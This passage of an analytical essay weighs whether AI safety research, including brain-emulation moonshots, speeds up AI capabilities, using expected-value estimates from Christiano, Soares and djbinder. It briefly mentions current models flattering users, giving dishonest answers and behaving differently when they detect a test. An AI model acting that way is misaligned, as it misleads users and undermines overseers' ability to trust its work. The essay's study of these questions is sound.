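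One of the critic's examples is the prompt "let's think step by step". It seemed a harmless way to get better answers from a model, but it worked on many kinds of problem and, in the critic's view, led to reasoning models. Reasoning models also needed large-scale reinforcement learning, and Google researchers had already shown that models did better when their prompts included worked reasoning, so the critic gives the prompt too much credit. The critic also notes that training on logic puzzles has improved models on unrelated mathematics, but the Lean provers got worse at other tasks after they specialised in formal proof. Conceptual reasoning is probably more likely than formal proof to carry over to other tasks, because so many of them use it.

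The critic also thinks trust will be the bigger obstacle. Current models sometimes flatter their users or give dishonest answers, so people would have reason to doubt a model's alignment research even if the model were very skilled. Greater skill could even make flawed work harder to spot. The critic would rather work on trustworthiness, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they notice a test. Greenblatt and Stastny also say the AI must be trustworthy, so the disagreement is partly about which problem will still be unsolved when it matters. The critic expects companies to improve conceptual reasoning anyway, by building larger models or by training for it. If that is right, the safety project would do less good and less harm.

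Some supporters answer that a small safety team is unlikely to speed up companies that spend billions on capabilities. The critic replies that these supporters can't also claim that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and useful for all AI research, since companies would already have improved it. Supporters could consistently say that companies neglect the skill because it is of little use for capabilities. The neglect is some evidence of that, but companies may also have neglected it because they were busy with problems that are easier to measure, and they could copy a method once somebody showed that it worked.

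The critic isn't confident that the research would do net harm, and says they would be persuaded by examples of narrow skills improving without any method that others could apply more widely. Supporters could look for such an example on a small scale by improving a model's answers to philosophical questions, then testing whether it had also become better at predicting which changes to a training run would work. If it had, they would know before publishing the method.

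## How large is the speed-up beside the safety gain, and how bad is it?

In most of the cases so far, safety work seems to have brought advanced AI forward by a few hours to a few weeks. Whether that is a lot depends on how much good the work did and how much harm a speed-up of that size does. Safety researchers have made rough estimates of both, and they disagree mainly about a few numbers.

### A three-factor estimate

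*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the London AI safety company Conjecture, argues that safety researchers accept weak excuses for speeding up AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter, almost certainly Paul Christiano, replied that the argument needed numbers and supplied some. Much the same estimate appears in another discussion from about that time, where somebody credits the person who made it with the early work on human feedback.

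His model multiplies three numbers:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much safety researchers who ignore spillover speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse a month of faster AI is than a month of safety progress is good. He guessed 10.

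C is greater than 1 because other work, such as writing laws and repairing companies' software, also helps prepare for advanced AI. If advanced AI arrives a month sooner, every kind of preparation loses a month. If ten kinds of preparation matter about equally, C is 10.

Suppose safety researchers are 10% of the field. If they all worked on capabilities, they would contribute about a tenth of each year's capabilities progress. Their safety work contributes a tenth of that as a by-product, which speeds up capabilities by 1% of a year, or 3.65 days. If C is 10, this speed-up is as bad as losing 36.5 days of safety progress. But the same researchers also make a whole year of safety progress, so the harm is 10% of the gain. If they are 1% of the field, the harm is 1% of the gain.

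Christiano thought even this was too high, because he had treated capabilities research as the only thing that brings advanced AI closer. He put its real share below 30% and attributed the rest to more computing power, experience with products and newly trained people. He estimated that the harm is about 1% of the gain.

He said that others in AI safety seem to put B closer to 1, or closer to 10 for good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a share of the safety gain, with C still at 10.

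| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

He would think spillover worth considering if B were 1, and a major factor in choosing projects if B were 10.

B can't average 10 if safety researchers are a tenth of the field, because they would then produce as much capabilities progress by accident as the whole field produces on purpose. A B of 10 is more plausible for a single project. Suppose 50 people work for five years in a field of 50,000. They are 0.1% of the field, so with a B of 1 they would bring AI forward by 0.1% of five years, or about 1.8 days. With a B of 10 they would bring it forward by about two and a half weeks, and RLHF may have done something like that.

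### The people who founded the laboratories

The estimate leaves out what safety-minded people did besides research. They helped found OpenAI and Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter argued that if founding these companies counts as capabilities work, the safety community did a very significant share of all such work in the past decade, and that estimates that ignore this are far off. If the share were a fifth, A × B would be 20%, and with C at 10 the harm would be twice the safety gain.

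Christiano agreed that deliberate acceleration matters far more than the by-products of safety research. He thought OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety on balance, and that Anthropic had a better chance of doing more good than harm, though its plan made him uneasy. He judged the companies separately from the by-products. This seems right, because people who start an AI company have chosen to advance AI, and a safety researcher can decline to join them without giving up any safety topic.

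Past effects may also be a poor guide to future ones. Another commenter pointed out that for years few researchers outside the safety community took very capable AI seriously, so the people who did had an unusually large effect. Now most leading companies take it seriously, so each additional person who does adds less. Someone replied that many of the newcomers are only following fashion, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still produce more of the ideas that advance it.

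Moonshots have a similar problem, because they train people as well as producing tools. If an emulation project runs out of money, its engineers will need jobs, and AI companies pay well. Counting the project's papers would not measure the effect of engineers taking their skills to those companies.

### What it costs to avoid useful topics

If B is large, safety researchers could avoid the topics most likely to help capabilities. Christiano thought this would do more harm than the spillover. He argued that avoiding 30% of possible topics would reduce safety output by much more than 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get in one another's way.

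That figure looks high, since people who leave one topic can still do useful work on another. Suppose a topic's output grows with the square root of the number of people on it. Moving everyone out of 30% of the topics and into the rest would then reduce total output by about 16%. That is more than the 10% harm at the top of his range, and avoiding the topics would remove only part of that harm. The loss would be larger if the avoided topics were unusually useful, which is likely because work on the problems of today's systems tends to help both safety and sales.

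Christiano had a related disagreement with someone who appears to be Dan Hendrycks, the co-author of the paper on capabilities externalities. Hendrycks wanted researchers to aim for as little spillover as possible, since people under commercial pressure are good at persuading themselves that a trade-off is worthwhile. Christiano replied that ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities are better than one unit of safety alone, where a unit is whatever takes a given amount of labour to discover. By his numbers, a unit of capabilities advances a field between ten and a hundred times larger, so its harm is A × C, or between 0.1 and 1 unit of safety. The mixed project is therefore worth at least 9 units of safety, compared with 1 for the pure project.

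Hendrycks's rule is still easier to enforce, because a reviewer can check whether a method raised a general test score but can't easily check a guess at C. But this advantage shrinks for moonshots, where the spillover may appear only after the project has ended.

### Research that takes time however many people do it

Nate Soares of MIRI rejects the idea that research is good whenever it advances alignment more than capabilities. His *A note about differential technological development* (2022) describes a toy model in which aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those person-years in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each because every step depends on the one before it.

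If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the safety work. A project that completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AI forward by two years is fatal, because the long serial pieces, whose steps must be done in order, will finish a year too late. Soares thinks theoretical work, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, is mostly serial, while observing how today's models behave is mostly parallel.

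The toy model has a sharp threshold because it fixes the arrival date, which nobody knows. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, the chance of having at least 25 years is 62.5%, and each year of speed-up reduces it by 2.5 percentage points. A one-month speed-up reduces it by about 21 basis points, which is a lot, but a one-day speed-up reduces it by less than one basis point.

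Commenters under *A note about differential technological development* asked whether building advanced AI also has serial parts, which must be done one after another. If it does, a safety project that does only the parallel part of capabilities work won't make AI arrive much sooner. For example, a better training method may have to wait for a chip factory that takes four years to build. Christiano thought Soares had offered no real evidence that alignment is more serial than capabilities. Another commenter noted that engineering speeds up enormously in wartime, when governments assign many more people to it. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

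The model also gives an odd result for people who expect advanced AI soon. If advanced AI is five years away, nobody will finish 25 years of serial research before it arrives, so losing another month makes no difference. That research then matters only if governments stop AI for decades, or if AI systems can do 25 years of thinking in much less time. Automated researchers at AI companies make the second possibility more plausible than it was in 2022, but they have done best on problems with clear measures of success, which are the kind that can be worked on in parallel.

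Several moonshots are slow, serial projects. If a human brain map won't be ready until about 2040, a byproduct that speeds up AI progress also shortens the time in which the map could be useful.

### Would somebody else soon have done it?

Conjecture rejects the excuse that speeding up AI does little harm if others would soon have done the same work. It argues that the market for ideas is inefficient, since few people worked on the most advanced models before ChatGPT and they were under little commercial pressure to try everything. It adds that progress compounds, so a small early step has a large effect later, and that many researchers using the same excuse would together speed AI up a lot.

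The argument about compounding is mistaken. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that if progress is exponential, a discovery shortens the wait for advanced AI only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. Suppose AI's abilities double every year and a new method raises them by 5%. The field would have gained that 5% in 26 days, so every later milestone arrives 26 days sooner, even though the difference in ability keeps growing. The time saved stays constant on any growth curve where the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is.

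Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, growing at 20% a year. After ten years, the discovery will have added about $12 billion. But if total investment started at $100 billion and also grew at 20% a year, the extra is still 2% of the total, and spending is still about 40 days ahead of where it would have been.

Compounding matters more if the discovery makes the whole field grow faster, for instance by convincing investors who would otherwise have stayed away, as ChatGPT may have done. The effect can also shrink, because the discovery doesn't speed up the supply of chips and trained people.

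Conjecture is more convincing about inefficient markets, though less so now than in 2023. Many companies now compete to improve language models, so somebody will probably find any easy improvement soon. But few people are looking for the rules by which neurons change with experience. The excuse that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery is therefore weaker for moonshots in neglected fields than for ordinary alignment research.

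The three-factor estimate already counts every safety researcher, so it partly addresses the worry that many small speed-ups add up. But judging a single project by how replaceable it is can still mislead. If three safety teams are racing to the same method, each can truthfully say that the others would have found it within months. If all three had held back, the method might have arrived years later.

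### Using up potential early

The other excuse concerns overhang, the unused potential of existing AI systems. If people ignore it for years and then exploit it all at once, AI could improve abruptly and catch everybody unprepared. On this view, using the potential as it appears makes progress smoother, even if it makes AI arrive somewhat sooner.

Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because progress also depends on things that take time regardless, such as investment in chips. People would then lose a year now and gain half a year later. If a later year is twice as valuable for safety as a present one, the loss and gain cancel out. If it is only 1.5 times as valuable, the net loss is worth a quarter of a present year.

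He expected later years to be much more valuable, because researchers can study dangerous behaviour better in systems that show it and because society takes a risk more seriously as it gets closer. He therefore thought faster progress had been good on balance until about GPT-3, and had probably been bad since. Conjecture largely agreed but put the change at around GPT-2.

Conjecture objected that nobody can draw a clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. It cited chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. It said players of the text game AI Dungeon had known the technique for years before it spread, and that the delay had drastically slowed AI. Christiano answered that the idea was obvious, became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it, and wasn't part of products such as ChatGPT. The later success of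 reasoning models makes the technique look more important than he allowed in 2023, though publicizing it earlier might not have led to those models much sooner.

Another commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* described an ideal case. Suppose everyone knew that advanced AI was exactly ten years away, and a button would deliver the next five years of research today, followed by a five-year standstill. Pressing it would be good, because safety researchers would have five extra years to study more advanced systems without advanced AI arriving any sooner. In real life, impressive new systems attract money and give other researchers ideas, so the standstill doesn't happen. Unpublished work by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, also provides a little evidence against Christiano's assumption that progress slows after a jump. It found that large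 advances didn't seem to change the later rate of progress, though it used limited data and no rigorous statistics.

The overhang argument gives little support to moonshots. It justifies using existing potential early, but a half-finished moonshot usually creates new potential that nobody is ready to use. An accurate model of how neurons learn might go unused for ten years until somebody has the computing power to build on it, and the result could be the sort of jump that Christiano wanted to avoid.

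Conjecture also wanted people to demand overwhelming evidence before advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, partly because any one group can do it without the others' consent. Asking the others first would help with that problem. Later in 2023, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wanted to pay for better measurements of what language models can do. The officer expected this to speed up AI, and surveyed 47 senior people working on AI risk about it. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. A critic pointed out that the survey wasn't anonymous and that the officer had a lot of influence over funding, but few moonshot funders have consulted others even this much.

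### What is a month worth?

C is a ratio, so we can't tell from it whether a month matters much in absolute terms. That depends on how much the probability of catastrophe rises if advanced AI arrives a month sooner. Nobody has measured this increase, but people's views about AI imply rough values for it.

Dario Amodei's claim in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger implies that each extra month matters a lot. If two more years would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, each month would reduce it by an average of about 42 basis points. Eli Lifland thinks a year or two is far too little, but he could still value each month about the same. If ten years would reduce the chance from 50% to 5%, each month would reduce it by an average of about 38 basis points.

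A commenter under Soares's note gave a much lower figure. The commenter focused on the period between when people understand roughly how advanced AI will work and when AI far beyond human ability arrives, and thought each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If the period is five years, shortening it by a month would lose about 0.01% to 0.02% of that value.

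| Assumption | Price of a month (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Two more years would halve a 20% risk | 42 |
| Safety needs 25 years of serial research, and AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in 10 to 50 years | 21 |
| Each doubling of a five-year period is worth 0.5% to 1% of the future | 1 to 2 |
| The risk depends only on how capable AI is, not on how long people have had to prepare | 0 |

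The harm also depends on which month people lose. If a byproduct speeds up AI today but has no effect on later progress, people lose a month with today's systems and have just as long with the more dangerous ones that come later. Amodei's extra year or two would come from slowing development of the most advanced models, when time may be much more valuable. So the estimate of 42 basis points is probably too high for an early leak and about right for one that helps a company through the last stages.

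Earlier AI could also save lives. About 5 million people die each month, or roughly 6 in every 10,000. If advanced AI ended nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a month's speed-up would save about 5 million people. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the same speed-up would kill about 34 million people on average at 42 basis points of added risk, and 1 to 2 million at 1 to 2 basis points. In the lower range, a person who cared only about people alive today would want AI sooner. But the benefit is probably much smaller, because no medical technology has ever spread that fast.

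Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing makes the case for people alive today in more detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest example, a person with 40 years left to live might expect about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and disease, so they would live longer on average by accepting any risk of death below about 97%. This example compares having superintelligence with never having it, so it gives little guidance on whether to wait a year for a safer version. When he allows for safety improving over time, he often finds it best to go quickly at first and pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That fits the idea that a month near the end is worth more than a month now. The conclusion changes a great deal if future generations count, since they would lose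 everything in a catastrophe but little from a short delay.

Earlier AI might also protect people from other disasters. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, including a one in ten chance from AI. The remaining risk averages about 0.6 basis points a month. Even if safe AI immediately removed all of that risk, getting it a month earlier would offset only part of the table's lowest positive estimate of the harm from a month's speed-up.

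In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord also questions whether advancing progress is good at all. He shows that the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes at a fixed date, as it would with a natural disaster, advancing everything by a year gives people an extra year at the highest level they reach. If humanity's own technology causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year. AI is an obvious candidate for such a technology. Ord concludes that it may be better to change the kind of progress than its speed, which is the idea behind differential technological development.

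### How the 2023 numbers have aged

Christiano expected C to rise as the world started to respond to AI, and it probably has. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Many organisations are also repairing vulnerable software, so each lost month now means losing more work by more people. If C is now 30, the harm in the central case is 3% to 30% of the safety gain instead of 1% to 10%.

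But C would fall if safety research had become more valuable too. Researchers can now study models that deceive people or exploit their tests, and they have AI systems to help. In 2023, Christiano thought he might later decide that faster progress had been worth having, because safety work done that year had mattered so little compared with later work. If so, he undervalued the kind of research people can do today.

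A has changed in ways that are hard to measure. As AI systems do more of the research, the number of people matters less and computing power matters more. If OpenAI's Superalignment team really got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, the low end of his range for A may be more realistic. That lowers the estimated harm from safety work, but only because safety work is such a small part of the whole.

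### Why the average can mislead for a moonshot

The three-factor estimate describes all safety research together, so a B of 0.1 is compatible with large differences between projects. For example, 99 projects out of 100 could have no spillover while one has a B of 10. A funder who thinks a proposal resembles that one project should use a much higher B for it.

Automated alignment research is the most likely candidate. Resolution, a well-funded alignment organisation that is hiring widely, plans to automate alignment research. Richard Ngo, who has worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he is increasingly worried this plan will produce a lot of capabilities progress. A B near 1 would be plausible for such a project, because the system it builds could do capabilities research as well as alignment research.

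The safety gain can also differ from the average. Suppose a moonshot has a 4% chance of success and, if it succeeds, is worth fifty times as much as an ordinary safety project of the same size. Its expected gain is then twice the ordinary project's. With A at 1%, B at 1 and C at 10, its harm is 10% of the ordinary project's gain, or 5% of its own expected gain. If the chance of success is instead 0.2%, the moonshot's expected gain is only a tenth of the ordinary project's, and the harm cancels all of it. Funders can seldom tell a 4% chance from a 0.2% chance, so this uncertainty may matter more than any doubt about C.

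Counting AI researchers also makes little sense for some moonshots. An emulation project would employ microscopists and neuroscientists, most of whom wouldn't have worked on AI otherwise, so their share of the AI field is a poor measure of their effect on it. djbinder's 0.8-day estimate for emulation funding avoids this problem because it starts from neuroscience's past contribution to AI, but it is also an average.

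## Should expected-value estimates subtract the speed-up?

In principle, expected-value estimates should subtract the speed-up, because a funder who wants to know how much good a project does on average has to count the harm too. In practice, the subtraction improves decisions only if someone can estimate the harm well enough. Brain emulation is the best case for trying this, because djbinder's 2026 memo estimates both the safety benefit of a $100 million project and its speed-up. Subtracting the speed-up turns a tiny gain into a larger loss on most assumptions about how much time is worth.

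### The formula

*Hits-Based Giving*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the funder considers them equally promising.

The example assumes that a failed project does no harm. If each failure instead caused 100 deaths, the risky grant would prevent 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 410 deaths on average, and the certain grant would be better.

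For a safety moonshot, the same subtraction is:

net value = chance of success × value of success + value of partial results − speed-up × price of time

or, in symbols,

N = pV + R − ST

where the net value N is in basis points of reduced risk of catastrophe.

- p is the chance that the project succeeds and that its success makes a difference. A finished tool that nobody uses doesn't count.
- V is how far a success of that kind lowers the probability of catastrophe.
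- R is the average safety gain from unfinished work, allowing for the chance that there is none.
- S is the expected counterfactual speed-up. It averages over every outcome, including full success, and leaves out anything that other people would have done just as soon.
- T is the price of time. It should already allow for any good that earlier AI would do, so a person who thinks faster AI is safer would use a negative number.

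For the hypothetical moonshot in the table of three outcomes, pV is 10, R is 0.4 and S is half a month. At 10 basis points a month, the speed-up subtracts 5, so the net value is 10 + 0.4 − 5 = 5.4, as before.

### Where the emulation benefit comes from

djbinder expects purpose-built AI to outclass emulated people, so emulations would matter only if governments recognised the danger and agreed to a moratorium on further AI development long enough for people to build and use them. djbinder estimates the benefit of spending $100 million now in three steps.

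The $100 million would make emulations arrive slightly sooner. If advanced AI is ten years away, djbinder guesses that all the emulation research done before then would cut about two months from the time needed to build an emulation afterwards. The $100 million would pay for about 15% of that research, so it would save 0.3 months, or nine days. If advanced AI is further away, the field has time to achieve more, but the $100 million pays for a smaller share of the research, so the saving never exceeds about 0.3 months.

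Nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. djbinder assumes that building an emulation takes 12 months once advanced AI can help, and that the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing in any month. The chance that it collapses in just those nine days is then about

0.3 × h × e^(−12h)

The chance that the nine days make the difference is largest, at 0.9%, when moratoriums last a year on average (h = 1/12). If they lasted about eight years on average, it would be just under 0.3%, because the emulation would probably be ready in time anyway. If they lasted only a few weeks, it would be close to zero, because nine days wouldn't be enough to help. djbinder settles on 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

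Finally, djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that world politics allows a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1%. If both hold, djbinder assumes that having emulations before the moratorium ends would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1,000 basis points, and calls this assumption generous.

The benefit is therefore 1% × 0.3% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points. djbinder concludes that the $100 million would probably not be cost-effective.

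### Subtracting the speed-up

djbinder estimates from neuroscience's past contribution to AI that the same money would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days, and calls this "essentially negligible". The memo doesn't subtract this speed-up from the benefit. The arithmetic below does, using djbinder's inputs and a price of time that isn't from djbinder.

The project breaks even if 0.8 days of speed-up adds 0.03 basis points of risk, or about 0.04 a day and 14 a year. If speed-up adds risk at a higher rate, the project does more harm than good. The break-even rate is about 1.1 basis points a month, close to the lowest positive rate implied by people's views about AI risk. Those positive rates ranged from about 1 to 42 basis points a month.

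If a one-year speed-up instead does 100 basis points of harm, or about 8 a month, then a 0.8-day speed-up does 0.8 / 365 × 100 = 0.22 basis points of harm, seven times the benefit. The result varies a good deal between djbinder's low and high estimates of the speed-up, but at this rate of harm the project is worthwhile only if the speed-up is zero.

| Speed-up from $100 million | Harm at 100 bp a year | Benefit minus harm | Break-even price of a year |
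|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | +0.03 bp | None |
| 0.2 days | 0.05 bp | −0.02 bp | 55 bp |
| 0.8 days | 0.22 bp | −0.19 bp | 14 bp |
| 4 days | 1.10 bp | −1.07 bp | 3 bp |

A loss of 0.8 days outweighs a gain of nine because the nine days help only in the 1% of futures where emulations are useful and there is a moratorium, and even then they seldom change the outcome. The 0.8 days are lost in nearly all the other futures.

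The speed-up is negligible compared with the years that remain before advanced AI, but the benefit is even smaller. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, then on average a benefit of 0.03 basis points would save about 25,000 lives, and a harm of 0.22 basis points would cause about 180,000 deaths.

The size of the grant matters too. djbinder thinks that a $10 million project would give half the benefit of the $100 million one, because the first dollars do the most good. The speed-up formula has no diminishing returns, so a tenth of the money causes a tenth of the speed-up.

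| Project | Benefit | Speed-up | Harm at 100 bp a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.015 bp | 0.08 days | 0.022 bp |
| $100 million | 0.03 bp | 0.8 days | 0.22 bp |
| $1 billion | 0.05 bp | 8 days | 2.2 bp |

djbinder thinks the $10 million project might be worth funding. The subtraction matters most there, because it could reverse the decision. The project does slightly more harm than good at 100 basis points a year and slightly more good than harm at 50.

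### What the calculation leaves out

The formula multiplies the average speed-up by the average harm per day lost, which is right only if the two are unrelated, but they may be related. djbinder thinks the most likely speed-up is zero, so the average comes mostly from futures in which AI companies badly need an idea from the brain. In those futures, today's methods may have stalled and people may have had many more years to prepare, so losing a day may do less harm than average. But the borrowed idea might be the one that finally makes dangerous AI possible, and losing a day at that stage could do much more harm.

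If a moratorium holds, AI companies can't immediately use what an emulation project leaks, so the leak may do less harm in the futures where the project helps. But a leak could also make the moratorium easier to evade, as Benson-Tilsen fears, and the project would then weaken the moratorium its benefit depends on.

The memo also counts no safety benefit from partial results, so R is zero. Byrnes would disagree, because he hopes that brain maps will show how people come to be kind. A 2% chance of a discovery worth 10 basis points would add 0.2 basis points to the project's value and roughly cancel the central estimate of the harm. After subtracting the speed-up, a funder could reasonably support or refuse a mapping project, depending on whether they share his hope.

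The benefit also depends on guesses. For it to match a harm of 0.22 basis points, the chance that emulations are useful and a moratorium is in place would have to be about 7%, instead of djbinder's 1%. Some supporters of emulation would accept that figure. Benson-Tilsen would raise the estimate of harm, which becomes 2.2 basis points if emulation research helps AI ten times as much as ordinary neuroscience does.

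Besides making AI arrive earlier, a safety project can backfire by prompting a company to release a system it would otherwise hold back. Suppose a company holds back a system because it sees a 5% chance of disaster, then releases it once a new safety method has cut the chance to 1%. The company may accept that risk because other people would bear most of the damage, but everybody else has gone from no risk to a 1% risk. A half-finished verification project could have this effect if its proofs covered the easy parts of a system and made the whole look safe. The formula captures this only if the funder allows for the company's reaction when estimating V and R.

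### The case for subtracting

Funders already count good side effects. A funder might credit an emulation project with possible treatments for brain disease, and ARIA counts AI companies' possible use of its proof tools as a benefit. If a funder counts the good side effects of unfinished work and ignores the bad ones, its estimate will be too high. The estimate will be most misleading for moonshots, because side effects are most of what a typical moonshot produces.

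The harm also falls mainly on people outside the project. Suppose 5,000 people work on AI safety. If a project brings advanced AI forward by one day, each of them loses a day of work, or about 20 person-years in total. The people running the project wouldn't notice this loss, nor would a reviewer who looked only at the project's own staff and results. Economists make the same argument about factory smoke, because a factory's accounts leave out what other people pay to clean their laundry.

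Subtracting the speed-up can also change which of two good-looking projects a funder prefers. Suppose one project would reduce risk by 1 basis point and bring AI forward by five days, while another would reduce risk by 0.5 basis points with no speed-up. Judged by benefits alone, the first is twice as good. If each year of speed-up adds 100 basis points of risk, the first project's harm is about 1.4 basis points, so it is worse than doing nothing. If each year adds 30, its harm is about 0.4 and it is still slightly better than the second. To choose between them, the funder only needs to judge whether a year of speed-up adds more or less than about 37 basis points.

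### The case against subtracting

The strongest practical objection to subtracting the speed-up is that the numbers are too uncertain to use. djbinder's high estimate of the speed-up is 20 times the low one, and the harm from each year of speed-up could be anything from zero to about 500 basis points. Multiplying the two gives a harm of zero to 5.5 basis points for a $100 million emulation project. A funder who subtracted such a rough figure from a careful estimate of the benefit might rank projects mostly by the errors in the harm estimates.

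But the emulation benefit is a rough estimate too. If each of djbinder's 10% guesses could be as low as 3% or as high as 30%, the benefit ranges from 0.003 to 0.27 basis points, roughly a hundredfold difference. Leaving out the harm also amounts to estimating it at zero. When evidence about a project is thin, it is better to start from what similar projects have done and move only part of the way toward the new estimate.

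It is also uncertain whether earlier AI would do more harm than good. This affects the size of T but doesn't remove it. If a funder sees a 70% chance that a year's speed-up adds 200 basis points of risk and a 30% chance that it removes 100, the expected effect is still an increase of 110 basis points. Only a funder who thinks the two possibilities nearly cancel out can ignore the speed-up for this reason.

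Another common defence is that somebody else would soon have produced the same spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika make this argument about their own paper, which tested whether AI agents behave morally in text adventure games. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, they modified a popular software library to generate text faster. They acknowledge that this contributed to capabilities research, but argue that the effect was small because other tools already gave similar speedups.

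This is a good defence in their case, but S already accounts for replaceability, so a funder shouldn't discount the harm for it again. The benefit also needs to be discounted for replaceability.

Subtracting the speed-up can change a funding decision, although some people think it is pointless because a project that does so little good is already a bad bet. Suppose a funder requires at least 1 basis point of reduced risk per billion dollars. On djbinder's numbers, the $100 million emulation project would have to deliver 0.1 basis points and delivers only 0.03, so the funder would reject it without considering the speed-up. The $10 million project needs only 0.01 and delivers 0.015, so it passes until the funder subtracts the harm.

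The difference between a useless project and a harmful one also matters when the money comes from outside the safety field. Suppose a billionaire offers to fund an emulation project with money that would otherwise go toward a yacht. If the project would be useless, it takes almost nothing from the safety field, and a safety researcher could happily advise it. If it would do net harm, the researcher should try to talk the billionaire out of it, or at least into a less harmful project such as mapping the brainstem.

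Starting a risky project with a plan to stop it if the spillover grows works badly for moonshots, because a project that stops halfway leaves behind tools without the safety gain. Research is usually easier to stop than to start, but stopping gets harder once people's salaries depend on the work, and the people who understand the project best are often its employees. The plan makes more sense if the funder chooses a stopping point that comes before the dangerous part, for example after mapping a brain but before working out how its neurons learn.

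### Alternatives to one number

A funder could instead approve any project whose spillover is below a set limit. This is quick and avoids arguments about how to value time, but a limit in days ignores what the project achieves. Under a one-day limit, the $100 million emulation project would pass with a speed-up of 0.8 days, even though its harm could be seven times its benefit. A project that reduced risk by 20 basis points and brought AI forward by two days would fail, although its harm would be only about 0.5 basis points. Applicants could also get under the limit by splitting one project into ten.

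A limit works better for deciding which projects need a closer look. For instance, a funder could estimate the speed-up only when the harm might plausibly exceed a tenth of the benefit. Most ordinary safety work would pass without further calculation, as Christiano's estimate of the average suggests it should, and reviewers could focus on the few projects where spillover might change the funding decision.

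Another option is to report the speed-up and the benefit separately. A grant proposal might predict a benefit of 0.03 basis points and a speed-up of 0.2 to 4 days, and readers could decide for themselves how much benefit a day is worth. This is more honest than a single net figure because people disagree far more about that value than about the arithmetic. djbinder's memo does roughly this, but it also shows the method's weakness. Without a common unit, a speed-up of 0.8 days looks negligible next to a benefit of 0.03 basis points.

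Reporting the break-even value would fix most of this. Readers can test a claim like "This project does net harm if a year is worth more than 14 basis points" against their own views, however much they worry about faster AI. The break-even value also shows when the disagreement doesn't matter. If it is 5,000 basis points a year, almost nobody has to argue about T.

Other people reject the whole approach because they think researchers have a duty not to help build a dangerous technology, whatever good might come of it. Most people would not sell an ingredient for nerve gas to raise money for a cancer charity, even if they expected the donation to save more lives than the gas would take. Such a duty also has practical advantages, since it doesn't depend on guesses about p or T, and people who want to do a project can't get around it by raising their estimate of the benefit.

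A strict duty not to contribute to capabilities would forbid too much. Nearly every safety result has some use for capabilities, so the duty would end most safety research while AI companies carried on. It is more plausible if it covers only deliberate or large contributions. It would then rule out founding an AI company to make AI safer, or publishing a training method mainly because companies would use it, but it would leave ordinary spillover as a harm to weigh. A moonshot could fall into either category. An emulation team doesn't aim to help AI companies, but Benson-Tilsen would say that it can easily foresee doing so.

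### What funders and checklists require

Published criteria mostly ask people to consider the harm but not to subtract it from expected value. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, which he then helped run, was willing to back projects with more than a 90% chance of failing. He expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, as they do in venture capital.

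Karnofsky thought that a funder should ideally weight every outcome by its probability and add up the results, including the harm from a partial success. Since that is rarely possible, he suggested using the best plausible case to judge how important a project could be, and the worst to decide how cautiously to approach it and how hard to look for counterarguments. With this approach, a possible harm leads to more scrutiny of a project, not a lower estimate of its value.

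Coefficient Giving still uses this approach. It looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable and whose partial success could be highly valuable, and it approves a grant only if the expected return is above a minimum. It suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Because failed bets can do harm, it sometimes prefers a safer project even when a riskier one has a higher estimated return.

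Looking at the best and worst cases is a poor way to catch spillover. For a safety moonshot, the harm often comes from partial success, which falls between those cases and which a reviewer might even count in the project's favor. The preference for projects with valuable partial successes would help only if the funder asked who would find them valuable.

Karnofsky's examples of past successes have a similar gap. They include the research behind the Green Revolution in farming, the development of the contraceptive pill and the growth of the US conservative legal movement. He says he chose them for the size of their impact, whether or not it was good. By that standard, the early work on RLHF was a great success. He sets ethical limits, such as avoiding deception and coercion, but these concern how funders treat people and don't cover risks from a project's by-products.

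Karnofsky is more careful about replaceability. He advises funders to hesitate before paying for something that suits another funder, since their money may only make it happen slightly sooner. A funder who already estimates how much sooner a grant makes good things happen could also estimate how much sooner its spillover makes advanced AI happen.

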